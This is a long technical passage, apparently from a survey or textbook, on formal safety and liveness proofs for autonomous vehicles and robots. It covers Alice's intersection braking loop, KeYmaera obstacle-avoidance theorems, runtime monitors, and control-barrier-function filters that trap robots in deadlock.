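The brake, the steering limit and the replanning each worked as designed. But the brake kept the van slow, which made progress impossible, and this was itself dangerous because the van was blocking traffic. Driverless cars that stop in the road have since caused similar trouble.

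The layers above could have intervened, but the path planner kept finding new paths, so it had no failure to report to them. The exits that Du Toit and colleagues describe were inside the traffic planner, whereas this loop ran through the path planner, the brake and the steering. The mission planner's check for a lack of forward progress was too slow to help, and it still had not reacted after the van had spent more than ten minutes trying to park.

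The team never saw the loop in the more than 300 miles Alice drove autonomously before the event, or in thousands of hours of simulation. It occurred only when a sharp turn, a low speed and a deviation large enough to trigger the brake coincided. The team had also tested each component separately, using reasonable-sounding assumptions about the others that nobody had stated formally. In 2008, Wongpiromsarn and Murray still wrote that one advantage of their layered design was that such tests could find most bugs before the team assembled the system. Five years later, Mitra and colleagues concluded that verifying components separately is not enough to guarantee safety.

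### A model of the van and its controller

*Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, by Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, models the van and its controller as a periodically controlled hybrid automaton. It is the full version of a formal analysis first published in 2008, the year after the event, as *Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*. The automaton is hybrid because some parts of its state, such as the van's position, change continuously, while others, such as the current path, change in jumps. It is periodically controlled because the controller recalculates its commands at regular intervals. Between calculations, the steering and acceleration commands stay fixed and the van moves according to differential equations. A new path or brake request may arrive at any moment but only takes effect at the next calculation.

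At each calculation, the controller uses two measurements. The deviation e₁ is the van's distance from the current straight segment of the path, and the disorientation e₂ is the angle between the van's heading and that segment. The steering angle it aims for is

φ = −k₁e₁ − k₂e₂,

where k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. The further the van is from the line, or the more it points away from it, the harder it steers back.

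In the model, the steering protection caps the steering angle at a constant δ times the speed v. With δ = 0.1, one of the values that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues try, a van moving at 5 metres per second can steer by up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. At 2 metres per second, it can steer by only about 11 degrees. Braking therefore limits the steering that the van needs to get back to its path.

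### Proving that the van stays near its path

The safety property is that the van never deviates from its planned path by more than a fixed distance. If the planner also keeps every path at least that far from obstacles, the van can't hit them.

A bound on the van's deviation from its path is too weak to prove on its own, because a van just inside the bound but pointing away from the path will cross it a moment later. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues therefore prove a stronger invariant that adds three conditions. The steering angle the controller calculates must stay within a limit φ₀, which restricts how far the van can point away from the path. The speed must not exceed a maximum, and it must be high enough for the steering cap to allow the calculated angle.

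A small example from the same paper illustrates their proof method. A controller has to keep a number close to 1, and it checks the number every 0.1 seconds. If the number is above 1, the controller makes it fall at 1 per second. Otherwise, the controller makes it rise at the same rate. A number that starts between 0.9 and 1.1 stays in that range forever, because it can move by only 0.1 between checks and each check sends it back towards 1.

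The proof for the van divides the states that satisfy the invariant in a similar way. If the controller calculates its commands near the edge of this set, the resulting motion must point back inwards wherever it meets the edge. If it calculates them further inside, the van's state must not be able to reach the edge before the next calculation. This holds if the time between calculations is at most c/b, where c is the shortest distance to the edge and b is the fastest rate at which the state can change. Neither check requires solving the differential equations.

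The invariant holds only if the emergency brake also meets two conditions. It may come on only when the van is moving faster than the minimum speed for steering, plus a small allowance for the delay until the next calculation. It must release before the van slows to that speed. Otherwise the van could lose the steering it needs to stay near the path.

### Proving that the van reaches the next waypoint

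Wongpiromsarn and colleagues define a series of sets I₀, I₁, I₂ and so on, each with tighter limits on deviation and steering angle than the one before, up to a certain point. They prove that on a straight segment, each control period takes the van from one set into the next, so it gets closer to the line and better aligned with it as it drives.

Progress follows from the same invariant. The van always moves at or above some minimum speed, and its heading is always less than 90 degrees from the segment's direction. The distance to the next waypoint therefore keeps falling, and the liveness proof relies on this decrease. Mitra and colleagues show that the van reaches the next waypoint within a time T, provided that brake requests are not incessant. T depends on the van's state, the waypoints and the brake requests.

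In this proof, safety also depends on progress. When the van reaches a corner, the next segment points in a different direction, so the disorientation jumps by the angle of the turn. A van that was already near its limits would then break the invariant. But a long straight segment gives the van time to settle close to the line, which leaves room for the jump.

### What the planner has to guarantee

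The proof holds only for some paths. Each segment must have a minimum length, and a sharp turn may come only after a long enough segment. Suppose the van has reached set Iₙ by the end of a segment, where its deviation is at most εₙ, and the path then turns by an angle σ. For the deviation from the new segment to stay within the original bound ε₀, the path must satisfy

εₙ|cos σ| + D|sin σ| ≤ ε₀,

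where D is the furthest that the van can travel in one control period. A similar condition keeps the steering angle within φ₀. In the examples that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues plot, with segments of up to 20 metres, a single corner may turn by at most about 14 degrees. A 90-degree left turn therefore has to consist of several gentler ones.

When the van replans, the new path must also start at the van's current position and point roughly where the van is heading, and the van must not be going too fast when the path arrives.

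Together, these conditions form a contract, which states what each component must guarantee and what it can assume about the others.

| Component | What it must guarantee |
|---|---|
| Path planner | Paths keep clear of obstacles, have sharp turns only after long segments, and start from the van's position and approximate heading |
| Emergency brake | It comes on only above a certain speed and releases before the van becomes too slow to steer |
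| Controller | If the planner and the brake meet their conditions, the van stays within the permitted deviation and reaches each waypoint |

The conditions on the planner and the brake depend on each other. Sharper turns require a larger φ₀, and the steering cap allows that angle only at higher speeds. With δ = 0.1, a path that needs 0.3 radians of steering requires a speed of at least 3 metres per second, and one that needs 0.5 radians requires at least 5. The brake must then also release at a higher speed. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write that they had never quantified this trade-off, and so had allowed both sharp turns and braking at low speed.

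The path planner's model contained the road and the obstacles but not the steering limit, so the paths at the intersection were correct in that model but incorrect in one that included the limit. Here, safety and progress can hold together only if the plan is correct, because a van that can follow its path doesn't deviate far enough to trigger the brake. Otherwise, the brake can limit the deviation only by preventing progress.

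Alice's software already had a format for contracts. Every instruction from one module to another had conditions for starting and finishing, and constraints to obey in between. The receiving module had to report whether it had accepted, rejected, completed or failed the instruction. Wongpiromsarn used this format to prove two properties of gear changes. The safety property is that the part of the controller that follows the path either has the right information about the current gear or commands full braking. The liveness property is that it has the right information again and again, unless the hardware fails. Full braking satisfies the safety property but not the liveness property, which requires that messages between modules eventually arrive. These contracts covered the exchange of messages, whereas the failure at the intersection came from the shape of a path.

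### Would the analysis have prevented the failure?

In simulation, the van completed a sharp left turn in 9.6 seconds when its path satisfied the conditions. When the path did not, the van braked and replanned repeatedly, much as Alice had, and the run lasted 25.7 seconds. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues conclude that an unfortunate choice of parameters, not an inherent flaw in the design, had caused the behaviour.

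If the team had attempted this proof before the event, they would probably have found the problem. The proof requires a minimum speed for steering, which would have led them to ask what happens when the brake comes on at low speed. Mitra and colleagues recommend such modelling because it makes the designers of each module state exactly what the rest of the system might do. Formal checking did lead to a change elsewhere in Alice's software. While using the SPIN model checker on the code that handled emergency-stop commands, Wongpiromsarn found that the van could miss a pause command if a run command followed immediately. The team then changed the code to queue the commands.

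But the researchers who analysed the loop already knew which components had caused it. Before the event, they would have had to pick out those few components from 48 programs. They also did the analysis by hand, because the equations for the van's motion were too complex for the automatic methods they proposed.

The proof also does not cover a van pulling away from a stop line, which is how the merge at the intersection began, because every state in the invariant has a speed above zero. For the same reason, it does not cover braking to a complete stop, which an emergency sometimes requires. Other drivers partly determine how often the brake comes on in traffic, so the team could not rule out incessant brake requests.

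The analysis also does not show that a suitable path always exists. If every path that fitted the junction turned too sharply, a planner that followed the contract would have to reject them all. Alice would then have waited at the stop line, which is safer than stalling in the intersection, but it would still have failed the test.

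## Proving that a ground robot avoids collisions and still reaches its goal

The proof about Alice covered how closely the van followed its path, but not whether the planner kept that path clear. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) also model the obstacles, including moving ones. They prove that a wheeled robot never drives into an obstacle. In separate theorems, with stronger assumptions, they prove that it can reach a waypoint or cross an intersection.

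The researchers used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. KeYmaera checks every step of a proof, and here it found 85% of the steps itself, while the researchers supplied the crucial invariants. Unlike SPIN, it can handle speeds and positions that vary continuously. It can also treat quantities such as braking power as symbols, so one proof covers every robot whose values fit the assumptions.

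### Hybrid programs

A hybrid program describes a controller's decisions together with the motion that follows from them. The robot's program repeats a control part and a motion part any number of times. In the control part, the robot has three options:

- It may brake with full power b at any time.
- If it has stopped, it may stay where it is.
- It may accelerate at its maximum rate A along a new curve, but only if its distance to every obstacle passes a test.

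The motion part consists of differential equations. For example, v′ = a means that the speed v changes at a rate equal to the acceleration a. The robot follows these equations for at most ε seconds, its longest reaction time, before it decides again.

The program does not specify which of the three options the robot takes, so a proof about the program applies to every controller that chooses among them. One such controller is the dynamic window algorithm, which inspired the model. It considers many speeds and curves, discards those on which the robot could not stop in time, and picks the best of the rest. The model restricts moving obstacles even less, allowing them to switch to any velocity up to a maximum V.

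Claims about a hybrid program α take two forms:

- [α]F means that F is true after all runs of α.
- ⟨α⟩F means that F is true after some run of α.

A run may end after any number of repetitions, and partway through a motion, so "after all runs" covers every moment at which a collision could happen. This makes it suitable for stating invariants. Mitsch and colleagues use "after some run" for progress. This condition is weaker than "eventually" in temporal logic, which requires progress to happen in the run the robot actually takes.

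### Who is to blame for a collision

No controller can rule out every collision, because a car may ram a robot that is standing still in a corner. Mitsch and colleagues therefore count a robot as safe if it can never be to blame for a collision. They define four versions of this criterion.

| Notion | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles | Who is to blame for a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
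| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle | They never move | Always the robot |
| Passive safety | It never touches an obstacle while it is moving | They have a known maximum speed | The robot if it was moving, otherwise the obstacle |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves obstacles enough room to stop | They also have a known minimum braking power and maximum reaction time | The obstacle, if the robot had stopped and left it room to brake |
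| Passive orientation safety | It avoids the obstacles it can see, and can always stop within the area it has seen | They have a known maximum speed, and those outside its view keep clear of it | The obstacle, if it came from outside the robot's view |

Under passive safety, a robot may stop right in front of a vehicle that can no longer brake in time. Passive friendly safety excludes this with a formula that combines a claim about all runs of the robot's program with a claim about what the obstacle is able to do. If the robot has stopped after any such run, there must be some run of the obstacle's program in which the obstacle also stops without a collision.

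Passive orientation safety makes the robot responsible only for what it sees ahead, which can help it make progress. If an obstacle is close behind, passive safety can force the robot to stop, even if a new curve would take it away from the obstacle. Passive orientation safety lets the robot drive away in the same situation.

### The braking distance

Suppose the obstacles stand still and the robot is heading straight for one at speed v. With deceleration b, it needs v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2b) metres. The invariant for static safety is that the distance to every obstacle is greater than this. Braking preserves the invariant because the robot's remaining braking distance shrinks by at least as much as its distance to the obstacle.

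Before accelerating, the robot has to look further ahead, because it may not decide again for ε seconds. In that time it travels εv + Aε²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + Aε. Braking from that speed takes another (v + Aε)²/(2b) metres. Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the test for static safety:

distance > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

A moving obstacle may approach at speed V until the robot has stopped, which takes up to ε + (v + Aε)/b seconds. The test for passive safety therefore adds V times this time to the required distance. The test for passive friendly safety also adds the distance the obstacle needs to react and brake.

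The table gives the result for a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and reacts within 0.05 seconds.

| Situation | Distance needed to accelerate |
|---|---|
| Obstacles stand still | 0.60 m |
| Obstacles move at up to 1 m/s | 1.70 m |
| The same, and each obstacle needs room to stop (it reacts within 0.5 s and brakes at 1 m/s²) | 2.70 m |
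| Obstacles move at up to 1 m/s, and the robot's brakes may deliver only half their power | 3.30 m |

Mitsch and colleagues list a distance of 0.61 metres for obstacles that move at up to 1 metre per second, but that is the rounded-up distance for stationary obstacles. Their formula gives 1.70 metres for the moving ones.

The ground robot keeps its braking distance in reserve, just as the corridor robot keeps enough charge for its trip home. If the ground robot reserves too much distance, it may not be able to move at all.

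One of the paper's examples is a robot in a doorway with 0.25 metres of clearance. It accelerates and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, reacts within 0.1 seconds, and assumes that obstacles move at up to 2 metres per second. Even at a standstill, it needs 0.42 metres of clearance to pass the test, so it is not allowed to set off. If it could assume stationary obstacles, it could drive through at about 0.6 metres per second.

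This caution achieves nothing if the nearest obstacle is the door frame. Mitsch and colleagues also prove passive safety for a model in which each obstacle has its own maximum speed. The frame's maximum is zero, so the frame alone no longer holds the robot back. In another version, the robot may accelerate gently when full acceleration would fail the test. These refinements make progress easier without weakening the safety guarantee, but they require more information about the robot's surroundings and more computation.

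### Why progress needs a separate proof

A robot that never moves satisfies passive safety. So does one that starts moving and then brakes for no reason, because the safety proof allows braking at any time.

Progress therefore needs its own proof, with stronger assumptions about obstacles. An obstacle constrained only by a speed limit could block the robot's path, wait for it to choose another, and then block that one too. Mitsch and colleagues argue that a liveness theorem must specify how much obstacles may get in the robot's way, whether the agents' goals conflict, and what counts as progress when the robot must take a detour. They prove four such theorems, all for motion along straight lines.

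| Task | Main assumptions | What they prove |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a waypoint | No obstacles, and a goal region long enough to stop in | Some run enters the region, and no run overshoots it |
| Cross an intersection | The crossing obstacle never drops below a minimum speed | Some run gets the robot across |
| Reach a waypoint by a deadline | As for the waypoint, with a long enough deadline | In every run, once the deadline has passed, the robot has stopped in the region |
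| Cross an intersection by a deadline | As for the intersection, with a long enough deadline | In every run, once the deadline has passed, the robot is across |

The robot must approach the waypoint slowly enough to stop inside the goal region. At an approach speed of w, the region must be longer than εw + w²/(2b), which is 0.55 metres when w is 1 metre per second and the other values are the same as before. The liveness proof relies on the number of control cycles left before the robot reaches the region, which decreases as the robot approaches, much like the number of cells left before cell 5 in the corridor example.

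The deadline must allow time to reach the approach speed, cover the distance, stop, and react to the instruction. A robot that starts 10 metres from the region needs 1 + 10 + 1 + 0.05 seconds, so any deadline over 12.05 seconds is long enough.

At the intersection, passive safety requires a maximum speed for the obstacle, so that it cannot arrive before the robot has stopped. The obstacle must also keep to a minimum speed for the robot to make progress, because an obstacle that parks in the middle would block the robot forever.

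The deadline also depends on the obstacle's minimum speed. If the obstacle is 6 metres from the intersection and never moves slower than 0.5 metres per second, it may take up to 12 seconds to arrive. A robot waiting 8 metres away then needs 0.05 seconds to react and 4 seconds of full acceleration to reach the intersection, so the deadline must be at least 16.05 seconds. As the minimum speed approaches zero, the deadline grows without limit.

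### "Some run" and "every run"

The waypoint theorem without a deadline guarantees only that some run reaches the waypoint, which is much weaker than guaranteeing that every run does. It holds even if the robot stays parked forever, as long as the robot could have driven to the waypoint instead.

The intersection theorem without a deadline is even weaker. Its program includes both the robot and the obstacle, so "some run" ranges over the obstacle's choices too. The theorem is therefore true even if the robot can get across only when the obstacle cooperates. Mitsch and colleagues note that a proof covering a fully adversarial environment is possible but difficult.

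Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, prove a claim of intermediate strength, [α]⟨β⟩F, where α is the full program and β is the same program with the current waypoint and curve held fixed. The claim means that whatever the robot has done so far, it can still reach the waypoint. This rules out dead ends but does not guarantee that the robot will arrive. The theorem assumes that the robot is moving and that the waypoint is still ahead of it, so, like Alice's invariant, it does not cover a robot that has stopped.

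To prove that every run reaches the waypoint, Mitsch and colleagues added a deadline, which turns the liveness property into a safety property that [α] can express. They also had to change the controller, because a robot that may brake or wait at any time can miss any deadline. The new controller must accelerate fully until the robot gets near the goal region, which is safe because the lane has no obstacles. At the intersection, the robot may still brake for the obstacle but must accelerate fully once the obstacle has passed.

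A claim about every run can also be vacuously true. A hybrid program abandons any run that fails a test, so a controller whose tests contradict each other may have no runs that last until the deadline. The claim "in every run, once the deadline has passed, the robot has arrived" would then be true but useless. For the waypoint, Mitsch and colleagues guard against this by also proving that some run satisfies the same condition. For the intersection, their theorem is worded as a claim about "a run", but its formula covers all runs, and no second formula states that some run satisfies the condition.

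### From the model to a running robot

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) stresses that a proof about a hybrid program applies to a real machine only as far as the program models the machine adequately. ModelPlex checks the model's adequacy while the robot runs. Beforehand, a theorem prover derives an arithmetic formula from the verified model. At each control cycle, a monitor uses this formula to compare the latest values of the robot's variables with the previous ones.

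The monitor checks whether the controller chose an option the model allows, and whether the robot and the obstacles moved as the model predicts. If either check fails, the robot takes a fallback action such as braking. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) cites a proof that the formulas behind these checks preserve the model's safety, so the controller itself does not need to be verified.

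Progress does not carry over in the same way, because a monitor can enforce only safety properties. When the monitor intervenes, it usually stops the robot, which is the one condition that Bohrer and colleagues' liveness theorem excludes.

Bohrer and colleagues leave obstacles out of their model, so none can block the robot. They do this because liveness is hard even to state for a robot that has to avoid obstacles. A planner supplies waypoints, each with a curve to follow and a range of permitted speeds. The safety theorem covers whether the robot stays near the curve and meets the speed limits at the waypoint, so avoiding collisions depends on the planner choosing safe waypoints.

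The liveness proof shows that the robot first brings its speed into the permitted range, then keeps it there while the distance to the waypoint keeps falling. Although this proof reuses the invariant from the safety proof, it took 589 manual interactions with the theorem prover and about 226,000 automatic steps, compared with 279 and about 54,000 for safety.

Bohrer and colleagues then generated a monitor, with a chain of proofs down to the machine code. They tested it on a simulated car, driven by four automatic controllers and by humans on three tracks. There were no safety violations, and all the controllers and drivers completed every track, except for one controller that failed on the fastest track. The check on the controller's decisions failed less than 5% of the time.

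The check on the physics failed much more often. With the best controller, the failure rate was 4% on a track with tight turns and 8% on one with medium turns, but 66% on the fastest track. The proof guarantees safety only while the physics matches the model, so it did not cover most of the drive on the fastest track. The robot had no violations there, but for most of the drive this was only observed in testing. The model also assumed perfect sensors, and the team had not yet tried the monitor on a real robot.

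### Recent work

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, use KeYmaera's successor to apply the method to a simulated car whose controller is a neural network. They prove that if the car obeys conditions much like the braking-distance test, it never hits the car ahead of it or behind it in a single lane, however long the trip, but they do not prove a liveness theorem.

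The network had learned to drive among cars that rarely braked hard. When the car in front made an emergency stop, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With a monitor derived from the proof, the network never crashed, and its average reward (the simulator's score for good driving) rose from 5.4 to 16.5. In this test, preventing crashes also improved performance because the car almost always crashed without the monitor.

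Prebet and colleagues also found that the simulator did not match its specification. In the specification, the "brake" action always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default setting, the action lowered the car's target speed by one step, so if a car was travelling at 10 with a target of 20, braking would speed it up to 15. A controller could follow a correct rule for when to brake and still cause a crash. The team trained a new network with direct control of the brakes.

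Another line of work aims to recover some of the progress that an agent loses to cautious assumptions. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) considers a train that has to stop before a certain point, although its exact braking performance is unknown. The controller starts with a pessimistic estimate and relaxes its braking rule as it measures the train's actual acceleration. New estimates may only loosen the rule, so a state classified as safe is never reclassified as unsafe. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

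*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies the waypoint theorems to Autoware, an open-source driving system used on real vehicles. Ishii re-proved safety and liveness from scratch for a slightly modified model, because the current version of KeYmaera X lacks some of the tools that the original proofs relied on. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses language models to find KeYmaera X proofs, which could reduce this kind of work.

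Ishii then recorded Autoware's controller on 163 driving tasks in each of two simulators and divided the recordings into several thousand overlapping stretches, each ending at a waypoint. With a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed, the vehicle met all the model's conditions and reached the waypoint in 84% of stretches in the simpler simulator and 77% in the more realistic one. At every tolerance Ishii tried, the vehicle reached its waypoint whenever it met all the conditions.

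This goes beyond the liveness theorem, which guarantees only that some run reaches the waypoint. But the study might not have counted a vehicle that stopped short as a failure. Planning or control failures left 7 tasks in one simulator and 19 in the other with no recording, and Ishii also excluded stretches that ended before the vehicle reached its target. The study checks only whether the vehicle follows its waypoints and leaves collision avoidance to future work.

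## Safety filters that leave a robot stuck: control barrier functions

When a check fails, the monitors for ground robots replace the controller's command with a fallback such as braking. A safety filter, which sits between the controller and the motors, changes each command only as much as safety requires. Many engineers build these filters from control barrier functions, which researchers have applied to walking robots, cars, quadrotors and teams of robots. Such a filter can keep a robot safe forever, but it can also stop the robot permanently in front of an obstacle that it could easily drive around.

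### How the filter changes a command

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory. A barrier function h gives every state a number, which is zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it is not. To keep the robot safe, the filter allows only commands that satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. Near zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. Some earlier methods did not let h fall anywhere, which was safe but needlessly restrictive.

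Many commands may satisfy this condition, so the filter looks for the one closest to what the controller asked for. If k is the desired command and u is the command that reaches the motors, the filter solves

minimise |u − k|² subject to ḣ ≥ −αh.

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers can solve many times a second. If the desired command already meets the condition, the filter does not change it.

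In this example, a robot's command sets its velocity directly, so it can stop instantly. Its goal is the origin, and its desired velocity is minus its position, which points at the goal. Distances are in metres and times in seconds. The obstacle is a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 0), so a suitable barrier function is the robot's squared distance from the disc's centre, minus 1. The table shows the robot approaching from the right along the horizontal axis, with α = 1.

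| Position | h | Desired velocity | Velocity after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 8 | (−5, 0) | (−1.33, 0) |
| (4, 0) | 3 | (−4, 0) | (−0.75, 0) |
| (3.5, 0) | 1.25 | (−3.5, 0) | (−0.42, 0) |
| (3.1, 0) | 0.21 | (−3.1, 0) | (−0.10, 0) |
| (3, 0) | 0 | (−3, 0) | (0, 0) |

At (3, 0) the robot touches the disc. Any movement to the left would take it inside, and the desired command has no sideways part, so the closest permitted command is to stand still. The robot remains safe but stuck there for ever. A different α would change how sharply it slows down, but not where it stops.

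Unlike in the dead ends of the corridor example, the robot here could still reach the goal safely by going around the disc. The safety rule and the goal are compatible from every safe position, so the robot gets stuck because of the method it uses to choose each step.

### Why progress gives way

Control engineers have a standard way to express progress. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and the controller has to make it fall:

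V̇ ≤ −γV,

where γ is another positive constant. V plays the same part as the countdown to cell 5 in the corridor. Ames and colleagues treat asymptotic stability, which means that the robot settles at its goal, as an example of liveness, and staying inside the safe set as an example of safety.

A controller can include both the progress condition and the barrier condition in one quadratic program, but they may conflict. For the robot at (3, 0), let V be half the squared distance to the goal, so V = 4.5, and let γ = 1. The progress condition then requires the robot to move left at 1.5 metres per second or more. The barrier condition forbids any movement to the left, so no command satisfies both.

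Ames and colleagues avoid this by adding a relaxation variable δ to the progress condition, which becomes V̇ ≤ −γV + δ, and a penalty pδ² to the quantity the program minimises. At (3, 0) the program sets δ to 4.5 and the velocity to zero. Relaxing the barrier condition instead would let the robot hit the disc. It makes sense to relax progress first because a robot that has fallen behind can usually catch up later, while a collision cannot be undone.

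The penalty depends only on the robot's current state. A robot that has stood at (3, 0) for an hour incurs the same penalty as one that has just arrived, so waiting there never increases the incentive to try something else.

Relaxing progress can also stop a robot in open space. If wind or a current pushes the robot away from its goal, the program may output a command that only cancels the push, because correcting further would raise the program's objective more than the smaller penalty would lower it. The plain filter, which adjusts a controller's command instead of trading off two conditions, can create new stopping points only on the boundary of the safe set.

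### When a small push is enough

Suppose someone nudges the robot at (3, 0) a centimetre upwards. The desired velocity still points at the goal, but it no longer meets the edge of the disc at a right angle. The filter removes only the part of the command that points into the disc, so the rest carries the robot along the edge.

If θ is the robot's angle around the disc, measured from its starting side, the robot's speed along the surface is 2 sin θ. The speed is zero at θ = 0, but any small nonzero angle roughly doubles every 0.35 seconds. After about 2.9 seconds the robot reaches 120 degrees, where the straight line to the goal is tangent to the disc. The filter then stops interfering and the robot drives to the goal. The point (3, 0) is therefore a saddle, a stopping point that attracts the robot from one direction and repels it in another. Only robots that approach exactly along the axis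 get stuck there.

If the obstacle is a wall instead of a disc, 10 metres long and 1 metre thick, with its near face running from (3, −5) to (3, 5), a nudge no longer frees the robot. At any point (3, y) on this face, the filter removes the leftward part of the desired velocity and leaves (0, −y), which carries the robot back to (3, 0). Even a robot that meets the wall at (3, 4), 1 metre from its end, slides 4 metres away from that end and stops in the middle.

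In general, whether the robot gets stuck depends on how flat the obstacle is where the robot touches it. Let d be the distance from the contact point to the goal, and R the radius of the circle that best fits the obstacle's surface there. For a robot facing its goal across the obstacle, the speed along the surface near the contact point is proportional to d − R. The robot slides away from the contact point and escapes if R is smaller than d, but slides back and is trapped if R is larger. For the disc, d is 3 and R is 1, so the robot escapes. For a flat wall, R is infinite, so the robot is trapped.

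The robot gets steadily closer to its goal as it moves around the disc, but moving along the wall takes it further away at first, from 3 metres at the wall's middle to 5.8 metres at its end. A command that always points at the goal will never move the robot away from it.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved a version of this rule for any convex Lyapunov function. The robot can stop on the boundary where the gradients of V and h line up, so that ∇V = c∇h for some constant c ≥ 0. Such a point is a trap if

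H_V − cH_h > 0,

where H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives of V and h, which describe how sharply the two functions curve. In other words, V must rise more steeply to either side than the obstacle's surface curves away.

In their example, even a round obstacle traps a robot. A disc of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3), and V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²), so a sideways displacement counts six times as much as a vertical one. At the top of the disc, c is 3 and the matrix has the value 6 − 3 = 3 in the sideways direction. This is positive, so the point is a trap, and a robot that starts at (4, 4), well away from the disc, never reaches the goal. If V weighted both directions equally, the value would be 1 − 3 = −2, which is negative, and a nudge would free the robot.

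The theorem requires a positive value in every direction, which is more than necessary. In this example, the value in the vertical direction is 1 − 3 = −2, but the barrier condition already holds the robot in place in that direction, so only the direction along the surface matters.

### Traps, circles and runaways

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that changing α, or choosing a different barrier function for the same safe set, does not move or remove these stopping points. If every stopping point is either a saddle or a trap, they also proved that a single obstacle of limited size in the plane produces one more saddle than traps, so the number of stopping points is odd.

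The proof is a counting argument. Each saddle has a path leading into it from outside, and these paths divide the safe area into as many regions as there are saddles. Every region contains exactly one point that attracts the robots in it. One of these points is the goal and the rest are traps, so there is one fewer trap than there are saddles. This means there is always at least one saddle, as with the disc.

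Mestres and colleagues give several examples of traps. In one, the obstacle is shaped like a peanut lying on its side, centred 4 units above the goal. Robots that approach from above slide into the dent in the middle and stay there. In another, the controls can push the system in only one direction, and the trap remains whichever linear controller the engineer uses with the filter, though a nonlinear controller might avoid it.

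A filtered robot can also keep moving without ever reaching its goal, which is called livelock. Mestres and colleagues describe a three-dimensional system whose desired motion spirals towards the goal. With a ball of radius 1 in the way, the filtered system can circle forever on the ball's surface, in a ring of radius about 0.92. This problem too persists for every choice of h and α. In two dimensions, a large enough α rules out such circles.

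*Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) shows that a safety filter can keep a system from reaching its goal even when the system is linear, with two state variables and one straight safety boundary. One case amounts to a cart with position q and velocity v, whose controller acts like a lightly damped spring pulling it back to q = 0. The safety rule is v ≥ q/2 − 1. Once the cart is beyond q = 2, the rule requires a positive velocity that increases with q, so the cart stays safe but moves away from its goal faster and faster and never returns.

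Unlike the robot at the disc, this cart is in a dead end, because no controller could return it to the goal without breaking the rule. But the filter also fails to return some carts that another controller could. Although α cannot move a stopping point, it affects how many runs end at the goal. Kiss and colleagues calculate a critical value of about 0.30 for α. At α = 0.20, only carts that start inside a closed loop around the goal return to the goal, and those outside escape. At α = 0.45 there is no such loop, although some starting states still lead away from the goal.

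### Robots that block one another

When several robots use filters, each one is a moving obstacle for the others. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) analyses robots that each have a goal and must stay at least a distance D apart. The barrier function for each pair is the squared distance between the two robots minus D², and each robot is responsible for half of the barrier condition.

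Two robots that meet head-on, each with its goal on the same line beyond the other, provably always end in deadlock. At first both drive freely. Then the robot that is faster or farther from its goal has to slow down, and later the other does too. The gap between them shrinks towards D and both come to a halt. Making one robot more aggressive does not help, because every command still points along the line, so neither robot moves aside. Three identical robots that start at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with goals on the opposite side, get stuck in the middle in the same way.

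Grover and colleagues describe deadlock as a balance of forces in which the pull of each robot's goal exactly cancels the push from the robots at distance D. A deadlock therefore always lies on the boundary of the safe set, where any closer approach would be unsafe. The number of possible arrangements grows from 1 for two robots to 4 for three and 18 for four.

If two deadlocked robots are equally aggressive, a slight misalignment lets them slip past each other, because their relative position behaves like the single robot at the disc. Sensor noise made this deadlock so hard to produce with real robots that Grover and colleagues had to place the robots in it artificially. The three-robot deadlock did occur in their experiments, and someone had to intervene by hand. A proof that two-robot deadlocks are vanishingly rare therefore doesn't show that deadlocks are rare in larger teams.

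### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is a small random push. It frees a robot from a saddle but not from a trap, and Grover and colleagues warn that the deadlock may return because the same controller takes over after the push. The push may also break the safety rule. The method in *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) detects an approaching deadlock and makes a small change to the robot's command before the deadlock occurs, which disturbs the robots less than rescuing them later.

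Grover and colleagues use a fixed manoeuvre to resolve the deadlock. When the robots have nearly stopped before reaching their goals, they rotate around each other at distance D until they have swapped places, then drive straight to their goals. Grover and colleagues prove that the deadlock does not return for two robots. The method covers only two or three robots, and for three it handles only the case where all of them are exactly D apart.

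For single robots, Reis and colleagues rotate the Lyapunov function V around the goal whenever the robot nears the obstacle's boundary. They also add a third condition to the quadratic program, which keeps the gradients of V and the barrier function from lining up. In simulation, every robot that had got stuck then reached the goal. The method requires a robot that can push in every direction and a V that changes when rotated, so V cannot be the ordinary distance to the goal. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) point out in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* that Reis and colleagues assume, without proving, that some command always satisfies all three conditions. Tan and Dimarogonas's own method needs no such assumption. It removes every unwanted stopping point in open space but only one type on the boundary, and it guarantees arrival only for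 robots that start near the goal.

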